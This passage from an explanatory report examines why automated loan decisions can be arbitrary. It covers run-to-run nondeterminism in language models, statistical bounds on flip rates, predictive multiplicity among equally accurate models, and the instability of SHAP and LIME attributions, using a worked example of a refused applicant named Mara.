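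Small movements in probability change a verdict only when the probability is near the cut-off. Rao and Callison-Burch ran 819 yes-or-no questions about students' chemistry answers through Jev five times, with a cut-off of 0.5. About 3% of the verdicts changed, all on questions where the probability was within 0.1 of the cut-off. Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 in four language models varied noticeably with the batch, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. They suggest that a single run may therefore be enough to estimate how exposed an output is to this variation. A verdict with a probability of 0.52 needs more re-runs than one with 0.99, but neither figure shows how the model would respond if details of the case changed.

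### Making a model repeatable

A server could process each request alone, but that would slow it down severely. Thinking Machines Lab proposed batch-invariant computation, which keeps the batches but makes the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Morph, all 1,000 runs matched with this method. Two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted it.

Repeatable answers are slower to generate because the GPU can't use the shortcuts that suit each batch size. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests in SGLang. When just one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower method, and the rate fell to about 415.

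The LLM-42 system verifies only the requests that need a repeatable answer. It first generates tokens the fast way, then replays them in fixed-size blocks, for which the GPU always adds in the same order, and releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it discards that token and those after it, and continues from the replayed token. Because requests that don't need a repeatable answer skip this check, the same mix of 11 requests ran at 911 tokens per second. *MarginGate* (2026) applies the flip condition by verifying only where the margin is small.

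Newer methods reduce the slowdown further. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few batch-dependent values that determine which calculation method the server picks. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant, which adds 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes, and its throughput is 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant computation.

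Other things besides batching can vary inside a server. *Vosti* (2026) also varied how the server divides up a long prompt and whether it reuses earlier work, and found mismatched raw scores in the repeatable modes of both vLLM and SGLang. None of these methods stops a vendor from replacing the model. To prevent that, a lender needs a fixed version, either its own copy or a dated one that the vendor promises to keep. The lender then has to do without later improvements and, if it keeps its own copy, pay for the hardware.

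In Zhang and Chu's tests, strict 32-bit arithmetic took 7.5 times as much GPU time as BF16 for the 4B model and 22.5 times as much for the 24B model. This is expensive at scale, but at $42.49 per million decisions, re-running one disputed case costs less than a hundredth of a cent. An investigator should also run the case under the original settings, because a strict re-run shows the decision the model would have produced with more exact arithmetic, which may differ from the one the deployed system produced.

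Some processes can tolerate variation in the text. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) distinguish differences in wording from differences that affect later steps. Two refusal letters with different wording, for example, would count as the same decision. The paper proposes fixing the configuration and the acceptance conditions in advance, then checking each result against those conditions before it takes effect. But a refusal on one run and an approval on the next could both meet the conditions, so this check does not replace re-running the case.

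### How many re-runs are enough

Suppose that each re-run has the same unknown probability p of ending differently from the original decision. If the re-runs are independent, the chance of seeing no flip in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the flip rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 20 re-runs produce no flip, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate is 13.9%, so the decision could still change about one time in seven. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 re-runs without a flip, because at a 1% flip rate the chance of seeing no flips in n re-runs is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 299.

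| Re-runs without a flip | 95% upper bound on the flip rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 299 | 0.997% |

Sending many requests twice, as Subramanian did, measures a model's average stability but gives almost no information about any single case. After one matching re-run, the upper bound on the chance that another run of that case would differ is still 95%.

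If some re-runs flip, the uncertainty about the flip rate is also wide. Three flips in 20 re-runs give an estimate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. If most re-runs flip, the original decision was the unusual result, and the applicant has a strong reason to object. A lender could take a majority vote over several runs instead of relying on one. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 trials matched the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability on average, and the most variable questions needed 15 trials.

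The assumption of independence is easy to violate. If the provider stores its first answer and returns it for every later request, 299 re-runs provide no more information than one. The same may be true at temperature zero if an investigator sends all the requests to an idle server, where the batch size never changes. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Jev changed none of its decisions across 96 repeated requests, yet 7 of 350 decisions changed between two rounds of data collection. Repeats in a single session can evidently miss variation that appears between sessions.

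It is therefore better to spread the re-runs over several days and different levels of load, with stored answers switched off and, if the original system sampled at random, a new seed each time. Even then, the bound applies only to the conditions the re-runs covered, not to later versions of the model. For software that is repeatable by design under recorded settings, one re-run, rather than 299, is enough to confirm the decision.

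### Repeating the same error

A system can be highly repeatable because it makes the same mistake every time. For example, a model that judges pairs of answers would get a perfect score for repeatability if it always chose the first one. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, partly by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a repeat reliability of at least 0.95 but were also among the most biased by position. The share of comparisons won by the answer in one position differed from 50% by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 12.5 for Gemini.

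Averaging over more runs doesn't remove errors that a model makes consistently. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that models grading essays gave consistent scores, but each model was biased in its own direction. It concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Switching to another model may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors that Jev made with most confidence and found that 96% of the language models' verdicts on the same questions repeated Jev's answer. Independent errors would have produced about 50% agreement.

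Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, built a small model that recommends support for students and has a flip rate of zero by design. The model learned to reproduce a rule Atkinson had written using hindsight about how each student's course ended. If that rule is wrong for a particular student, a model that has learned it perfectly will give that student the wrong recommendation on every run.

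## Testing whether an equally good model would decide the same

Re-running the same model can't show whether Mara's refusal depended on which past loans or training settings the lender chose when building it. Researchers use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where equally accurate models give the same person different decisions.

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that several models can fit the same data equally well but imply different accounts of how the data arose, so nobody can tell which account is right. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) examined the effect on decisions and proposed two measures of conflict between models. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change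 under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the developer replaced the deployed model with a single competitor.

### Why equally accurate models disagree

In an example from Marx and colleagues, two yes-or-no facts divide 100 people into four groups of 25. No rule that adds up weighted inputs, as Mara's formula does, can classify all four groups correctly. The best such rules get three groups right, and there are four of them, each wrong about a different group. All four are 75% accurate, yet any two disagree about 50 people, and each of the 100 people gets one decision from three of the rules and the opposite decision from the fourth.

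When two models make opposite yes-or-no predictions about a person, exactly one of them is right. If the models are equally accurate overall, each must be right for half of the people they disagree on, so you can't tell from their accuracy which one is right about Mara. Every disagreement is an error by one of the models, which limits how often they can disagree. If one is wrong for 10% of people and the other for 11%, they can disagree on at most 21% of people.

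Marx and colleagues looked for competing models at most one percentage point less accurate than the best model on COMPAS, a widely studied dataset on criminal reoffending. One competing model gave a different prediction from the best model for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one competing model gave a different prediction.

### Mara's application under three models

Suppose that refits on two other samples of old loans give the lender these models:

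Model B: score = 36 + 0.7 × income − 0.4 × debt-to-income ratio − 11 × missed payments

Model C: score = 46 + 0.3 × income − 0.7 × debt-to-income ratio − 4 × missed payments

Suppose also that both are exactly as accurate as the original model, with the same cut-off of 30.

| | Original model | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 40 | 36 | 46 |
| Income of 32 | +16 | +22.4 | +9.6 |
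| Debt-to-income ratio of 40 | −24 | −16 | −28 |
| One missed payment | −8 | −11 | −4 |
| Score | 24 | 31.4 | 23.6 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

Model B approves Mara because it gives more weight to her income and less to her debt. The original model and model C give her almost the same score for different reasons, so an attribution or advice that is correct for one may be wrong for the other.

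Model B scores some applicants higher than the original model does and others lower. An applicant with an income of 24, a debt ratio of 8 and two missed payments scores 31.2 under the original model and 27.6 under model B. For other applicants, refitting the model doesn't change the decision. Someone with an income of 70, a debt ratio of 20 and no missed payments scores 63, 77 and 53 under the three models, and gets the loan every time. The two admissions models that Lee and colleagues compared showed a similar pattern. Their average scores were almost identical, and their results differed most often for applicants in the middle of the range.

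### Building a set of models

Three models are too few to show how unusual the refusal was. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that works for any type of model. The developer chooses a type and finds the best version of it, then trains many more with different random seeds, settings and samples of the training data. To vary the data, the developer can use bootstrapping, which draws records at random and puts each one back before the next draw, so some records appear several times and others not at all. The developer then keeps the set of models whose accuracy on test cases is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's.

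Varying the training data matters more for finding conflicting predictions than training a huge number of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues created a dataset in which half of the test cases were impossible to predict from the inputs. When they trained 10,000 models on the same records, the models gave similar predictions for those cases, which badly understated the conflict. Just 200 models trained on bootstrapped records came much closer to the true level. On COMPAS, 500 models gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, while the more than two million decision trees produced by an exhaustive search did so for 52%.

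A lender also has to decide which design choices to vary. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites evidence that preprocessing choices strongly affect the size and diversity of the set of equally good models. Mara's lender might reasonably vary how it fills in missing values, but a model that used applicants' religion would not belong in the set, however accurate it was.

Researchers can train and compare many tabular models quickly. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained and compared several million in about ten hours of computing. Nobody can afford to retrain a large language model from scratch hundreds of times, so researchers usually vary only the final stage of its training.

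### Measuring agreement about one person

Cooper and colleagues measure agreement by self-consistency, the probability that two models drawn from a set of refits agree on a given person. If B is the number of refits, of which B0 refuse the person and B1 approve, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2·B0·B1 / (B(B − 1))

Of the B(B − 1) ordered pairs of different models, 2·B0·B1 contain one refusal and one approval. If the lender trains 100 refits and 64 of them refuse Mara, her self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 64 × 36)/(100 × 99) = 0.535. This is close to the bottom of the scale, which runs from about 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity.

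The chance that another refit would refuse Mara is about 64%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 54% to 73%. Her self-consistency of 0.535 is a different quantity, which measures how well the models agree with each other, whatever the lender originally decided. The "conflict ratio" of Frohnapfel and colleagues is simpler. It is the share of models in the minority, which is 0.36 for Mara.

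The lender can calculate all of these figures as soon as Mara applies, because none of them requires knowing whether she would repay. For the same reason, the lender can't use them to detect an error that all the models share. When Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on resampled COMPAS data, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was effectively 0.5.

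Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, derive a person's flip probability mathematically. They start from an ideal model that knows p, each person's true probability of repaying, and approves anyone for whom p is above 0.5. A person's flip probability is the share of models in the set that reverse the ideal model's decision about them. If p is 0.52, the ideal decision is right 52% of the time and the reverse is right 48% of the time, so reversing it costs an average of 0.04 correct decisions. If p is 0.9, the cost is 0.8. The accuracy tolerance works like a budget, and one reversal of the second kind uses up as much of it as twenty of the first. In a large dataset, the flip probability approaches

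1 / (1 + exp(C × |2p − 1|))

where C depends on the dataset and gets smaller as the tolerance grows. With C at 10, the flip probability is 50% for someone with p = 0.5, 12% for p = 0.6 and 0.03% for p = 0.9. If a looser tolerance lowers C to 3, the last figure rises to 8%. A loose tolerance therefore exposes even people whose cases are fairly clear.

With a tolerance of two percentage points, the average flip probability was 12% in a set of 1,000 German credit records and 7% and 5% in two larger datasets on incomes and health. These figures cover every assignment of decisions that is accurate enough, including those that no ordinary training method would produce. They also rely on estimates of p.

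### Medical scans and prison releases

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks on five kinds of medical image. The main experiments used four network designs, with 50 models for each combination of design and image type. The 50 models differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The researchers counted an image as unstable unless all 50 models gave it the same diagnosis. With one design, 1.2% of blood-cell images were unstable, while with another, 50% of breast ultrasounds were.

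The ultrasound models were trained on only 546 images and made more errors than the blood-cell models, which made more disagreement possible. A larger network raised accuracy on ultrasounds from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of stable images by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and overall stability barely changed, though some images became stable and others unstable. No patient received a diagnosis from these models, so the study doesn't show how often a doctor would have caught the difference.

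Equally good models can disagree much less than in the worst case. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that has supported decisions about parole and prison conditions in Catalonia since 2009. They used records of 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019 to build simple point-scoring models that predict whether a person will return to prison for a new crime within five years. They compared 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between demographic groups. On the 1,881 releases from 2019, two models drawn at random agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements involved people close to the cut-off.

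Singh and Castillo also derived the lowest average agreement that a pool of models with a given error rate can have. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Agreement is therefore lowest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. The models the search started from were wrong about roughly 35% of the 2019 releases. With that error rate, 78 models could have an average agreement as low as 54%. Actual agreement was far higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people, even though the weights in their formulas varied widely.

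The 91% figure is therefore compatible with many shared mistakes. It may also partly reflect how the researchers built the pool. As Singh and Castillo point out, every model had to satisfy the same fairness and design constraints. The models also learned from the same training records, and experiments by Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that resampling those records would have exposed more conflict. The medical study also kept its training data fixed, so its figures may be too low.

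### What to do with conflicting cases

A lender could average the models' scores. Mara's average over the three models is 26.3, so the lender would still refuse her. Averages and majority votes depend less on the luck of one training run, but a small group of models can still be unlucky. If 64% of all refits refuse Mara, a majority vote of three refits drawn at random approves her about 30% of the time, while a vote of 101 almost always refuses her. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, study this problem in small groups of language models. A larger group gives a more repeatable answer, but it costs more to run and is usually harder to explain. (Mara's case is an exception, because the average of three simple formulas is another simple formula.)

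Averaging also hides that the vote was close. Cooper and colleagues have the system abstain, or make no decision, when self-consistency is below a threshold such as 0.75. With 100 refits, at least 86 have to agree to reach that threshold, so Mara's application would have to be decided another way. In tests on an income dataset, the error rate was 8% on the cases the system decided and close to 40% on those where it abstained, compared with 17% for ordinary single models. But with one type of model, almost half of the COMPAS cases would fall below the threshold. If a system abstains whenever any competing model disagrees, the abstention rate equals the ambiguity, as *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out. By that rule, 44% of the people in Marx and colleagues' COMPAS test would get no automatic decision.

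Someone then has to decide those cases. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight and suggest that companies keep a small set of alternative models to spot conflicts as cases arrive. Banerjee and colleagues note that sending a correct prediction to an expert wastes the expert's time, while letting a wrong one through may harm someone. They assume that the expert is always right, but research reviewed by Lee and colleagues shows that real reviewers can reduce unfairness or add to it. In Allegheny County, the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation differed by 20% under the algorithm alone and by 9% when child-welfare screeners made the selections. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a bail recommendation and impose harsher terms when the defendant was Black.

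The lender could also pick a model at random for each applicant, which would give Mara a 36% chance of approval. This prevents one model's quirks from deciding every case. However, Singh and Castillo cite research showing that people tend to dislike it, and re-running the application could give a different result unless the lender recorded which model was picked.

For prison releases, Singh and Castillo instead propose giving each person the lowest risk score from any model in the pool, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This policy wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with an average of 43.0% for the models the search started from. It also missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, up from 17.0%. Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.2%, but since only 29% of the group reoffended, predicting "no" for everyone would have done about as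 well. Averaging the accuracy rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders, which gives both groups equal weight, shows barely any change. The policy mainly replaces wrongful flags with missed reoffenders, which may well be worthwhile when the alternative is keeping someone in prison without good reason.

Under the equivalent rule for loans, the lender would approve Mara because model B approves her. The lender would have to accept more defaults, and adding another model to the set could increase approvals but never reduce them.

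*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a way to reduce the disagreement itself. The method finds the pairs of models that disagree most and corrects their predictions using data held back from training. This may help where the data show that one model is wrong about a whole group of applicants, but it can't show whether an individual like Mara would have repaid.

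### Whether the set is itself arbitrary

All of these figures depend on which models the set includes. Frohnapfel and colleagues used a tolerance of ten percentage points in their main experiments, so a set whose best model was 78% accurate could include models only 68% accurate. A lender could fairly object that it would never have used a model that much worse than its best one. Marx and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on the statistical uncertainty in the models' measured accuracy, so that the set is likely to include the model that would do best in use.

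The choice of statistical test can determine whether the models in a set count as almost all equally good or as mostly inferior to the best one. When Lockfisch and colleagues compared confidence intervals for accuracy, only two of their 1,000 main models were distinguishable from the best model of the same design. Both were in one set of 50 abdominal-scan models. The researchers also applied McNemar's test, which compares two models' errors on the same images and is better at detecting small differences. On the test images, it distinguished 43 of the other 49 models in that set from the best one.

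Cooper and colleagues argue that research on multiplicity only moves the arbitrariness into the choice of models. They prefer to study all the models that a given training process produces, whatever their accuracy. This removes the need to set an accuracy tolerance, but someone still has to choose the training process. Frohnapfel and colleagues accept that a conflict ratio applies only to the chosen type of model.

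If the lender agrees that model B was an acceptable choice, that one model is enough to show that Mara's refusal depended on the choice of model. Refusals from every model in the set would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because the set may be too narrow. Either side could adjust the set to get the answer it wanted, so an investigator should insist that the lender fix the tolerance, the permitted choices and the number of refits before anyone sees how they affect Mara.

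### Uncertainty or injustice

In 2022, Black, Raghavan and Barocas called the existence of equally accurate but conflicting models a "crisis of justifiability". If another equally accurate model would have granted the loan, the lender can't defend the refusal by citing its own model's accuracy. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that when models produced by the same training process split evenly over a person, the process is too uncertain to justify either outcome. The EU's AI Act requires documentation of a high-risk system's "degrees of accuracy for specific persons", and Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that conflict between models is a good way to measure this. This is their interpretation, as the Act doesn't mention conflicting models.

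The lender could reply that it has to decide somehow, and that the disagreement shows only that three facts about Mara are not enough to predict whether she will repay. The mathematics of flip probabilities supports this up to a point, since under a tight tolerance the decisions most likely to change between models are those for people whose chance of repaying is near 50%. But if Mara's true chance is 90% and a third of the models still refuse her, those models are making an avoidable mistake that better data might correct. Because nobody knows her true chance, the lender can't tell from a count of refusals whether her repayment is hard to predict or the models that refuse her are making such a mistake.

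*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) draws on law and ethics, where people often judge a decision by the reasons behind it. On that view, the refusal is not unjust merely because model B exists, if the lender had good reasons for its data, its inputs and its cut-off. But the lender does need some reason besides accuracy for resolving the doubt against Mara, though whether she could win an appeal on this ground is a separate question.

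The argument that such decisions are unjust is stronger when they are less certain for one group than for another. In the German credit data, Dai and colleagues found average flip probabilities of 6.2% for women and 5.1% for men at a tolerance of 0.4 percentage points. One model within that tolerance approved men and women at equal rates, and a lender that ignored such a model would have trouble arguing that accuracy required unequal rates. But the fairer model reversed the ideal model's decision for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, so equalizing approval rates increased the difference in how often women and men were exposed to reversals.

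The philosophers Creel and Hellman, whose work Lockfisch and colleagues discuss, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong unless the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary one. Patients arguably have such a right, because they are entitled to consistent treatment based on evidence. A loan applicant's claim may be weaker as long as other lenders use other models. If every lender used the original model, Mara would be refused everywhere, and the existence of model B would not help her.

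## Ranking the inputs that drove the score

Even if everyone accepts the lender's choice of model, the lender still has to explain which of Mara's three facts led to her refusal. The usual answer is a list of attributions, which measure how far each input moved her score from that of a reference case. Anyone can calculate these by hand for Mara's formula. For a complex model, analysts mostly use LIME or Shapley values.

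### How the two procedures work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates the model near one case. The software makes many altered copies of Mara's application and has the model score each one. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to those scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and reports the formula's weights. For Mara's lender, it would find roughly the weights in the lender's own formula, which are 0.5 for income, −0.6 for debt and −8 for missed payments. Each weight is the change in score per unit of that input, and the units differ, so the −8 doesn't make the missed payment the main reason. With a more complex model, the weights also depend on how widely the copies vary, which the user chooses.

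Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the procedure starts from a reference case and changes its inputs to Mara's values one at a time, noting how far each change moves the score. Because the order can matter, it averages each input's effect over all possible orders. The attribution for input i is

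φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't include i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have Mara's values and the rest have the reference case's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when S is empty or holds both of the other inputs, and 1/6 when S holds one.

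The order in which inputs are changed matters only if they interact. Suppose the lender took off six extra points whenever a debt ratio above 35 came with a missed payment, and compare Mara with someone on the same income who has a debt ratio of 25 and no missed payments. If debt changes first, it lowers the score by 9 points and the missed payment then lowers it by 14. If the missed payment changes first, it lowers the score by 8 and debt then lowers it by 15. The averages are 12 for debt and 11 for the missed payment, which split the six extra points equally and add up to the whole 23-point difference between the two scores.

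### Two reference cases for Mara

Mara's actual formula has no interactions, so each input's attribution is its weight times the difference between her value and the reference value. The table compares her with the average approved applicant and with one applicant who narrowly passed.

| | Mara | Average approved applicant | Attribution | Applicant who just passed | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
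| Income | 32 | 44 | −6 | 30 | +1 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 40 | 25 | −9 | 40 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.25 | −6 | 0 | −8 |
| Score | 24 | 45 | −21 in total | 31 | −7 in total |

In the first comparison, between Mara and the people who usually get loans, debt contributes the most to the gap in scores. In the second, between Mara and one person who narrowly got a loan, debt contributes nothing, and the missed payment accounts for more than the whole gap. Both sets of numbers are exact, and they differ because Mara is being compared with different people.

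People who just passed also differ from one another. The applicant from the previous section with an income of 24, a debt ratio of 8 and two missed payments scored 31.2. When Mara is compared with that applicant, her attributions are +4 for income, −19.2 for debt and +8 for missed payments, so her payment record now counts in her favour. Averaging over many people who just passed is less arbitrary than choosing one of them, but someone still has to decide which people to include.

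The procedure also scores mixed cases that may not resemble anyone. If it gives the average approved applicant Mara's income but keeps the debt ratio at 25, the implied yearly repayments fall from 11,000 to 8,000. This does no harm in a weighted sum, but a complex model may produce odd scores for combinations absent from its training data. The alternative is to fill in the remaining inputs from people who resemble Mara in the inputs already set, which generally gives different attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as part of the question being asked, not as a technical detail of the calculation.

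### Noise in the calculation

For a model with d inputs, computing one input's exact Shapley value takes 2^(d−1) comparisons, which is more than half a million when d is 20. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the usual software, in 2017. It often estimates the values from samples to avoid this computation, so two runs can give different values for the same decision by the same model.

Hwang and colleagues measured this disagreement on four public datasets (two about credit, one about income and one about diabetes) with five types of model. They explained each test case five times, each with a new random sample of 100 reference cases, and compared all ten pairs of runs. In one example, a model confidently gave an applicant an adverse credit prediction. One run ranked the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit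 history highest.

How often this happened depended heavily on the data. With a neural network trained on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the leading input differed in 42.9% of the comparisons. On the diabetes data and the smaller credit dataset, the input that led on average over the five runs also came first in about 96% to 97% of the individual runs. The attributions usually changed very little, but when several inputs have almost equal attributions, a small change is enough to reorder them. This happened even for some predictions the model made with high confidence.

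Condensing the reference data into a few typical cases made repeated runs agree much better, but often on a different result from the one calculated with all the reference data. In the larger credit dataset, the top three inputs from the two methods differed by more than the researchers' threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons. An investigator who checks only whether repeated runs match would miss this difference.

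This source of instability is the easiest to remove. Explaining 9,000 test cases took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one GPU, or roughly ten seconds per case. A lender may not want to take longer than that on every application, but an investigator examining one disputed refusal has time to use all the reference data or average hundreds of runs. For models built from decision trees, a version called TreeSHAP needs no sampling. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, ran it ten times on the same input and got identical results.

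### Models of different types

Thackshanaramana's main study tested whether models that agree on a decision also agree on the reasons. It used four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression, all trained on each of 24 datasets. It kept the cases on which all five models made the same prediction (about 68%) and compared 93,510 pairs of input rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. LIME showed a smaller gap in the same direction on five of the datasets.

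Among defendants in the COMPAS data whom both XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, and logistic regression rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in the XGBoost model and age in the logistic regression. A lender that picks one type of model over another for a small gain in accuracy may therefore also change the reasons it gives applicants.

Thackshanaramana also attributes the disagreement to the type of model. The evidence is a second experiment, in which pairs of XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly while XGBoost and logistic regression still disagreed. However, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found in *The Attribution Impossibility* that XGBoost ignores the seed unless the user tells it to sample rows or columns, so each matching pair may have been the same model trained twice.

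The type of model clearly matters, but other results in Thackshanaramana's paper suggest that it is only part of the explanation. Two neural networks of the same type had an average correlation of 0.55, barely above the 0.51 to 0.53 between models of different types, so refitting the same type can change the ranking too. The logistic regressions were also less accurate on average than the tree-based models, and sampling noise may have affected their attributions, which did not come from TreeSHAP.

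### Refits and correlated inputs

Caraker and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable under a condition that correlated inputs often create. Their theorem concerns three properties of a ranking:

- **Faithful:** it puts one input above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every acceptable refit.
- **Complete:** it never leaves two inputs tied.

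If two acceptable models order some pair of inputs in opposite ways, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Mara's case illustrates the proof. Against the average approved applicant, the original model attributes 9 lost points to debt and 6 to income, while model B attributes 8.4 to income and 6 to debt. A complete ranking has to put one of the two inputs above the other. If it puts debt first, a stable ranking has to do the same for model B, but model B gives income more importance, so the ranking isn't faithful to model B. If it puts income first, it isn't faithful to the original model.

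The proof assumes that the models disagree, so its practical relevance depends on how often they do. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either one without losing accuracy, and randomness in training determines which one it uses. Caraker and colleagues show that, for two interchangeable inputs, either one is equally likely to rank higher in any given refit.

One paper surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models on each with different seeds. A dataset counted as unstable if at least one pair of correlated inputs appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 93% of those with 20 or more inputs. The survey counted a swap between any two correlated inputs, even ones far down the ranking, although the paper's introduction describes the 68% as cases where the most important input changes.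 The figure therefore shows that some instability is common, but not that the most important input usually changes.

The theorem and the survey both concern global importance, the average size of an input's attribution over many cases, whereas a refusal letter explains a single case. Caraker and colleagues argue that averaging over cases smooths out fluctuations, so single-case rankings should on average be at least as unstable as global ones. This assumes the gap between two inputs' attributions is about as large in one case as it is overall. For an applicant with average income and very large debts, the gap may be much larger, and refitting the model would then rarely change the order.

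Their direct evidence on single cases comes from a simulated lender with 10,000 applications. The model used eight inputs, five of which were correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants it refused, the top reason was not the same in all 25 refits. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which would make less difference to an applicant than a swap between debt and a missed payment. The simulation was also built to contain near-duplicate inputs. In real data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, the researchers found three pairs of correlated inputs but no unstable rankings, because one input in each pair mattered clearly more than the other.

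Caraker and colleagues address this by averaging the attributions over 25 or more refits and reporting a tie when two inputs are too close to separate. In the simulation, this gave every refused applicant a stable top reason. But the average describes a set of models, most of which never scored the applicant. To explain Mara's refusal, an investigator needs the attributions from the model that refused her. The refits help show whether "too much debt" reflects a stable pattern in the lender's data or whether another training run would have replaced it with "too little income".

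### What an attribution lets people infer

People usually want to use an attribution to predict something, such as what would happen if Mara earned a little more. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately rich types of model such as neural networks, some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing on specific questions of this kind. The proof covers methods whose attributions add up to the full difference in score, and whose attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. Shapley values have both properties.

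A model could give the same scores as Mara's formula at incomes of 32 and 44 but dip in between, so that an income of 36 scores lower than 32. Against the average approved applicant, Mara's income would still get an attribution of −6, which seems to imply that earning more would help, even though a raise to 36 would lower her score. Entering 36 into the model would reveal this, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that simple repeated queries of this sort can outperform SHAP. Anyone with access to the model should therefore treat an attribution as a suggestion of what to test.

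Applicants rarely have that access. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) examines what an explanation adds for someone who knows only the score and the general type of model. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other cases. Even exact Shapley values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, meaning a series of yes-or-no questions of any length. Mara's Shapley values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for cases that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough tree can handle those cases separately and still assign any scores to any finite list of other applicants. Explanations for more applicants don't solve the problem.

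If the tree's depth has a limit and the recipient knows it, the same Shapley values become informative. Mara's formula shows how much it helps to know that a model has a simple structure. If she knows that the model is a weighted sum and receives the comparison with the average approved applicant, she can divide each attribution by the difference in that input to get its weight. The weights are −6 ÷ −12 = 0.5 for income, −9 ÷ 15 = −0.6 for debt and −6 ÷ 0.75 = −8 for missed payments. She can then use her score of 24 to work out the starting value of 40, which completes the lender's formula. She couldn't recover the weight on debt from the comparison with the applicant who just passed, because she and that applicant have the same debt ratio.

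These results concern what someone can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still help developers explore data or find bugs. They also consider informativeness a minimum requirement, since an explanation could rule out a few possibilities and still not help Mara.

Attributions can also mislead people about which facts predict repayment. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews research by Wilming and colleagues showing that LIME and Shapley values can give weight to an input with no statistical link to the outcome. Local living costs, for instance, might not predict repayment by themselves but might help a model estimate how much of an applicant's income is left after expenses. An attribution to living costs would then accurately describe the model, but a letter that named them as a reason would wrongly suggest that people in expensive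 areas repay less reliably.

### How lenders turn attributions into reasons

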